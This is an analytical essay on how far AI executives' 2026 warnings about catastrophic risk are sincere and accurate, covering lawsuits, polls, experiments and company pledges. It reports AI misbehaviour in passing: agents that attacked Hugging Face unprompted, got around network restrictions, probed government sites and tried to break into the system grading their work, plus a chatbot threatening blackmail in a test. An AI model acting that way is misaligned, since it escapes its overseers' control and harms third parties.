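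The courts disagreed about what would have happened if Anthropic had refused quietly. In California, the judge found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, so the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. She noted that the private negotiations had stayed respectful and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The Washington majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Each ruling is defensible because the courts applied different burdens of proof to nearly the same facts, though the Pentagon's memo makes it hard to believe that publicity played no part.

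In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The dispute is fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two limits. It knew of the threat when it refused, and it later estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It may also have expected to gain some goodwill from customers and staff. The refusal is much weaker evidence that its leaders believe their warnings of extinction, because they could insist on the two contract terms without believing those warnings.

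### More honest, or only more guarded?

Some legal advice to AI companies is, in effect, to be vague. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. That protects the client, but it also encourages wording that investors and regulators can each interpret as they like.

Saying nothing can carry even less legal risk. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Federal law has a similar effect. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A listed company that never mentions catastrophe therefore runs less risk under that rule than one that discusses it and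 leaves something out.

SB 53 partly answers this objection, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, even if their executives stop giving interviews. The law also hasn't silenced their leaders so far. It took effect in January 2026, and Amodei and Sam Altman issued some of their strongest warnings later that year. This may be partly because the fines are small, and a victory for Public Citizen could make executives far more cautious.

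Anthropic's prospectus shows both effects. The company described specific incidents with its models because hiding them would have been dangerous, but it left out its chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Securities law probably didn't require that omission. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though a company can mislead investors by hiding facts that undercut it. The greater danger was that opponents would quote the estimate. Public Citizen and its allies sued 17 days after the prospectus came out, using leaders' warnings as evidence.

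Rules that require companies to report particular facts avoid much of this problem. A lab can comply with a ban on misleading statements by saying less, but staying silent would violate a duty to report a serious accident within 72 hours. Such duties work best for events that have already happened. No law can make a company's forecasts about 2030 models accurate, and heavy penalties for wrong forecasts would mostly discourage executives from sharing them.

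## What do the warnings do to public opinion and politics?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this objection in September 2026, two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. She thought AI companies were more comfortable with that subject than with data centres' effect on the environment, hacking by AI agents, mass surveillance or war, in which "these systems are already used to kill people".

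The objection dates back to at least 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. It combines two claims: that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, and that journalists, officials and funders neglect those harms. An experiment can test the first claim, but the second is much harder to test.

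### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about either its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

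Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, repeated the main measures from the first two. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
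|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, narrowly not significant | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that chance could explain the result after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which didn't reappear in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

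The first experiment even suggested that alarm about one danger makes people more worried about other dangers, as the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. But the effect was smaller in the third experiment, so the evidence for it is weak.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read five headlines once. They could also rate every danger highly, while a newspaper editor has to choose which dangers to put on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger but not the speaker, so their results don't show whether a warning from a company chief works differently from one by a professor. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present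 ones.

The third experiment was the researchers' own replication, and later work has addressed a different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and changes in their fear of catastrophe don't show whether they came to care less about surveillance.

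### Do officials and journalists get distracted?

Shoker was talking about public debate, and the experiments don't settle how the warnings affect it. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what the warnings do to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Evidence that warnings change agendas has to establish cause as well as timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One step in that objection is that the talk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build AI then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money took attention from present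 harms.

Search data also suggest that extinction did not dominate public attention, at least until 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

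Anthropic complicates Shoker's argument, because its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance shows that a company can warn about extinction and still fight over present uses of its models. But one company's conduct doesn't show what regulators were working on. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Washington Post that money pouring into rival AI camps had polarised policymakers when civil rights needed more of their attention. Her observation is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

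### What people fear and whom they trust

Hickok's remark appeared in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post's story. The article also reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

The foundation's published test was narrower. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which was most and least compelling, to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Someone can fear extinction and still find a message about their child's chatbot more persuasive. The result is fairly credible, though, because the foundation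 would presumably have liked its central concern to do better.

Extinction can still attract an audience, though watching a video takes much less commitment than lobbying a senator. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail, and it flopped. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views.

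*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The first answer includes military use and surveillance. Since only 33% chose the second, the September warnings hadn't persuaded most people that rogue AI was the bigger problem.

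The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 47% of respondents must have been in both groups, sharing a fear with executives they don't trust. Pollsters haven't asked exactly whether people believe what companies tell them about risk. Gallup (2026) asked a fairly similar question and found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

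These are mostly American attitudes. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust of AI brands almost only in rich English-speaking countries, while trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose nearly everywhere else.

### Did the warnings turn people against AI?

David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) blamed the companies, arguing that people had believed what they heard. It cited Quinnipiac figures showing that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026.

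The rise is real, but its cause is uncertain. People were also hearing about layoffs, electricity bills and chatbots that harmed children. If the labs' warnings were the main cause, the wave of warnings in September should have pushed the figure higher, but Quinnipiac found 53% at the end of that month and called it little changed. The question is about daily life, however, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction.

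Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" for the Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed a book about AI wiping out humanity, which links the suspect to the idea but doesn't show what caused the attack. Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### The companies soften, mostly about jobs

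In mid-2026 several news outlets reported that AI executives had become more reassuring. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026) and The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* compare the executives' old statements with their new ones. The dates of those statements support the reports, but the executives had become more reassuring about jobs specifically.

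| Speaker | Earlier | May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025: whole categories of jobs could vanish | "Delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by now |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Didn't want to be a "prophet of doom", though "enduring job loss" remained possible |
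| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026: AI would fully automate much office work within 12 to 18 months | Had meant individual tasks, not whole professions |

Amodei's June remarks, reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026), were a change of emphasis more than a retraction. Others at Anthropic also emphasized different things. In the week of Altman's remark, co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Both could be right, because McCrory was describing the past and Olah the future.

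Anthropic did not soften its warnings about loss of control. It published its essay on self-improving AI on 4 June, during the supposed retreat. OpenAI did tone down its forecast of a fully autonomous researcher that month.

Executives may have softened their talk about jobs to calm the public before selling shares. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) linked the change to both the expected listings and growing hostility. The State of AI claimed that bankers wanted less fear, but it named no banker and relied on a report by Cal Newport that some investors had privately asked founders to stop frightening customers.

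The other explanation is that the forecasts were proving wrong. The economist David Autor offered both explanations in the Journal's article, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026). He said executives may have noticed that the labour market hadn't collapsed, and that it is bad business to announce that your product will destroy the economy. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large layoffs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Many of these executives have no AI model to sell, which suggests that the change wasn't only a sales tactic by the labs.

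### The alarm returns in September

By September, AI companies were using the language of fear more than ever, although The State of AI had predicted in June that they would quietly drop it. In an essay on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei warned about AI agents seizing the internet and called for slower development. Altman agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Microsoft said in a code of conduct published on 14 September that AI should stay under human control.

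Amodei's essay doesn't fit easily with the idea that companies hide their fears before a share sale, because Anthropic's prospectus was only six weeks away. Amodei cited the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), stocks slipped on the Monday after the essay because investors worried that a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres. That is one journalist's explanation of a single morning's trading, but it doesn't fit the theory that warning of danger is good for business.

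The change in executives' warnings partly fits Shoker's complaint that the conversation was avoiding present dangers. Between May and September, the most prominent executives became calmer about jobs, the issue voters cared about most in the Seismic test, and more alarmed about losing control of AI. But their main example was a hacking incident, which is one of the present dangers Shoker meant.

### Trump calls it a hoax

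President Trump responded to the September warnings with six social media posts in one day. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", compared it with climate change and the Russia investigation, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a live interview and told the audience that robots would not take over. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election.

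Trump and Sacks both dismissed the labs' warnings, but their reasons conflict. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. Trump asked why any industry's leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin the labs, asking for them is a poor way to shut out rivals. Trump took the request as a sign of bad faith or bad business sense, but it could equally mean that the executives are frightened.

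Other political figures moved in the opposite direction. By April the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed a declaration calling for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The Inquirer noted that such allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears, so their support doesn't show that extinction warnings persuaded them. In September the United Nations' human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action, and the Security Council held a meeting on AI that Altman attended.

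The warnings and capability claims also reach foreign governments. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had singled out Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities, in an article calling AI the main battleground of global technological competition. Anthropic had presented Mythos as a reason for caution, but the same announcement can encourage a rival government to try to catch up.

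Trump's posts don't seem to have turned AI into an ordinary party dispute, at least not quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, a concern that crossed party lines, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.

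## How can an outsider judge whether a warning is sincere and accurate?

An outsider can start by asking how often a company would give the same warning if there were no danger. A company that benefits from warning people is more likely to raise false alarms, but its warnings can still be true. A sincere company can also be mistaken, so even an outsider who trusts it has reason to check the evidence.

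### What one warning is worth

Suppose a company could warn about 100 possible dangers, 50 of which are real (all figures here are invented). If it warns about 90% of the real dangers, it gives 45 true warnings. If warnings also bring it money or attention, it might warn about 60% of the unreal ones, which adds 30 false warnings. Only 45 of its 75 warnings are then true, so hearing one raises the probability that a danger is real from 50% to 60%.

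Now suppose the company loses something by warning, so it warns about only 10% of the dangers that aren't real. It gives 45 true warnings and 5 false ones, so a warning raises the probability that the danger is real to 90%. The company is no better at spotting real dangers than before, but it raises fewer false alarms.

| Probability before | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
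|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

If a warning would badly hurt the company, that can also discourage it from giving a true one, as in the third row, and then its silence is less reassuring. The last two rows start from a lower probability. Two people who agree completely about a company's motives can still disagree about the danger after hearing its warning, because they disagreed about the danger beforehand.

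False alarms include honest mistakes. Suppose a company with no motive to exaggerate would still warn about 30% of unreal dangers because its researchers had misjudged them. Its warning would raise the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 75%, so even a sincere warning would leave a lot of doubt.

Nobody knows a real company's false-alarm rate, but six tests help to estimate it. Four mainly test sincerity: how much the speaker loses by making the statement, whether the speaker held the view before having an incentive to express it, whether the speaker tells every audience the same thing, and whether the speaker acts on it. The other two also test accuracy: whether the statement could turn out to be wrong, and whether outsiders can check it.

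### What the companies said in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. According to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his proposal. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis did too.

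| Date in 2026 | Statement or decision | Condition or limit | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei promises to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and calls for a slower pace | The slower pace needs other companies and governments | METR began assessing Anthropic |
| 12 September | Altman says a listing now would be "ill-advised" | Until at least 2027 | OpenAI had not listed |
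| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Until it is confident of its safeguards | It announced on 23 October that training had resumed |
| 29 September | AI companies join a White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | None | It had raised $81.3 billion |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait and discloses a training delay | It may lengthen both | Training due to start in January |

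The agreement between Amodei and his three supporters is much weaker evidence than four independent warnings would be. All four men knew about the same attack and run companies with similar interests, and the three supporters were responding to Amodei. Four independent warnings, each as informative as the one in the first row of the earlier table, would raise the probability of danger from 50% to about 84%.

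### What does it cost the speaker?

The theory of costly signals implies that a sacrifice is convincing only if a company that didn't believe its own warning would refuse to make that sacrifice. OpenAI's pause lasted four weeks. The company resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also abandoned a training run in which an agent had got around its network restrictions, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. But ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running, so the company kept its revenue.

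Altman probably gave up less by making his remark about a listing. By waiting, OpenAI gives up a chance to raise money from the public, but it was losing far more money than Anthropic and could still raise billions privately, so it had ordinary business reasons to wait. Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a listing is also weak evidence of insincerity. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that a special share would leave the founders largely in charge, so new shareholders can complain about a delay but can't easily prevent one.

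Companies gave up very little by signing the White House accord. Meta and Nvidia are among the six companies that agreed to its first deadlines, alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. If companies will accept a commitment whether or not they fear AI, their acceptance doesn't show which of them fear it.

A company can game this test by presenting something it had to do as a sacrifice. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced its pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down, so continuing might have hurt OpenAI more than pausing. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and at other times has no choice.

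### Does the view predate the incentive?

Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he had a company to promote, but his call for a slowdown is much newer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei now writes that the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says that studying those models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises.

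That is a reasonable argument, but he made it when his company was ahead and about to sell shares. His long record is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence about why he chose this remedy at this moment.

OpenAI began slowing down before Amodei's essay appeared, so it wasn't simply copying a rival's message. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and was pausing some work. Eleven days later OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. On 9 September, three days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that labs might need to slow down as monitoring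 became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

However, all of this came after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI both a good reason to worry and a reputation to repair. This test can't separate belief from incentive when the same event creates both. A company can also game the test by quoting an old, general fear to support a new, specific demand.

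### Does every audience hear the same thing?

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus much the same thing about slowing down as Amodei had told the public in September, so it passes the test on that point.

It did worse with lawmakers. Its confidential draft bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reported.

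Hassabis backed an essay whose first argument was that AI was speeding up AI research. A month later, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research. This makes his endorsement harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove that he was insincere. He might have found the Hugging Face attack a sufficient reason to slow down, or expected the speed-up to come later.

A company can pass this test by being equally vague with everyone. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through labs acting jointly and governments changing incentives. In the same document, OpenAI made detailed proposals on cybersecurity but said its proposals on pacing would come "soon". An investor and a safety researcher could both accept that position without agreeing on how much OpenAI should slow down.

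### Could the statement turn out to be wrong?

Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents could soon be capable of seizing the internet is hard to check, even though the 6 to 12 months he gave end in September 2027. He was describing a swarm that was more capable than the one in July and just as badly misaligned. If no swarm has seized the internet by then, he can say, perhaps correctly, that better safeguards prevented it.

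A forecast about test results would be easier to score. For example, Amodei could predict that by September 2027 a frontier model with its safeguards switched off will take over a simulated network of a stated size in at least half of its attempts. Independent testers could then check the prediction without waiting for a disaster.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders can't show that OpenAI broke this condition, because only OpenAI knows how confident it is. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Outsiders could much more easily show that Anthropic broke this promise, because a single use of the model for that purpose during the wait would break it.

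Companies can game this test by making their small promises precise and leaving the large ones vague. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days was absurdly little. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after reading the new essay he thought Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when it needed to stop.

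Häggström assumed that once self-improvement took off, there would be six more generations of Claude before AI reached the level he fears, an assumption he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, and the six-week training delay brings the total to 126 days, or about four months. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the delay Anthropic has offered on its own is about a third of the shorter period. Amodei expects the rest to come from agreements that don't yet exist.

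### Can outsiders check it?

Nobody outside Anthropic can see whether its researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days. Evaluators with the same access as employees probably could, which is why Amodei calls giving them that access the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

METR has already provided one useful check on Amodei's warning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This supports the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, so readers no longer have to rely on his word for it. It doesn't show that people will lose control of the resulting models, which is the more important part of his warning.

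The public account of the escape that preceded OpenAI's pause comes mostly from OpenAI. The company reported that its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Outsiders contributed more information about the separate incidents involving government websites. Condon reported that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of any impact.

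A company can game this test by choosing a friendly checker or showing it only part of the evidence. The White House accord, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, may not prevent that. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are set.

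### Does conduct follow?

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained in September why investors might not mind the talk of a slowdown. Randall quoted him as saying that investors would worry if the companies were "genuine" and said they would stop listing shares, using more computing power and training models, but "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the eleven months to August.

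Luria was right about what the companies were saying, but Amodei hadn't promised any of those things. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so buying computing power doesn't contradict that. But it makes a long delay harder to afford, because Anthropic has to pay for the computing whether or not it has a new model to sell.

Anthropic has done more than it promised in September. It brought in evaluators and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. The Straits Times reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, postponed the full internal use of one, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But its 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends. So there is better evidence that he fears what he describes than that Anthropic would accept a long delay by itself, and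 the company hasn't said that it would.

Musk's record is less encouraging. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, then announced a new frontier lab, xAI, that July. His support for Amodei's proposal deserves little weight until his own company slows some of its work.

Companies can game this test by stopping one visible activity while related work continues, or by behaving well until people lose interest. The next check comes in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training. If it starts on schedule, it should be able to say which safeguards improved during the delay, and METR should be able to confirm the improvements.

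### A reassurance from Meta

In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." The remark carried little risk for him and suited Meta's interest in open models. Suppose a company in Meta's position would reassure people 90% of the time if AI were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. An outsider who thought the probability of danger was 50% would lower it only to 47% after hearing the company's reassurance.

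The age of LeCun's view counts more in his favor. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people, because they hadn't evolved as animals had. He already worked for Meta, but he had much less reason to say this, because the Llama models that gave the company a large stake in rules on open release were still years away. He probably meant what he told the *Journal*.

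LeCun's phrase "complete B.S." is too vague to test, but he has also made claims that people could check. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. That mistake doesn't make him wrong about the danger, but his confidence rested partly on the limits he saw in these models.

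His argument about domination has held up better, though it may not be very reassuring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone, but according to Amodei, they tried to break into the system grading their work and attacked targets unrelated to their task.
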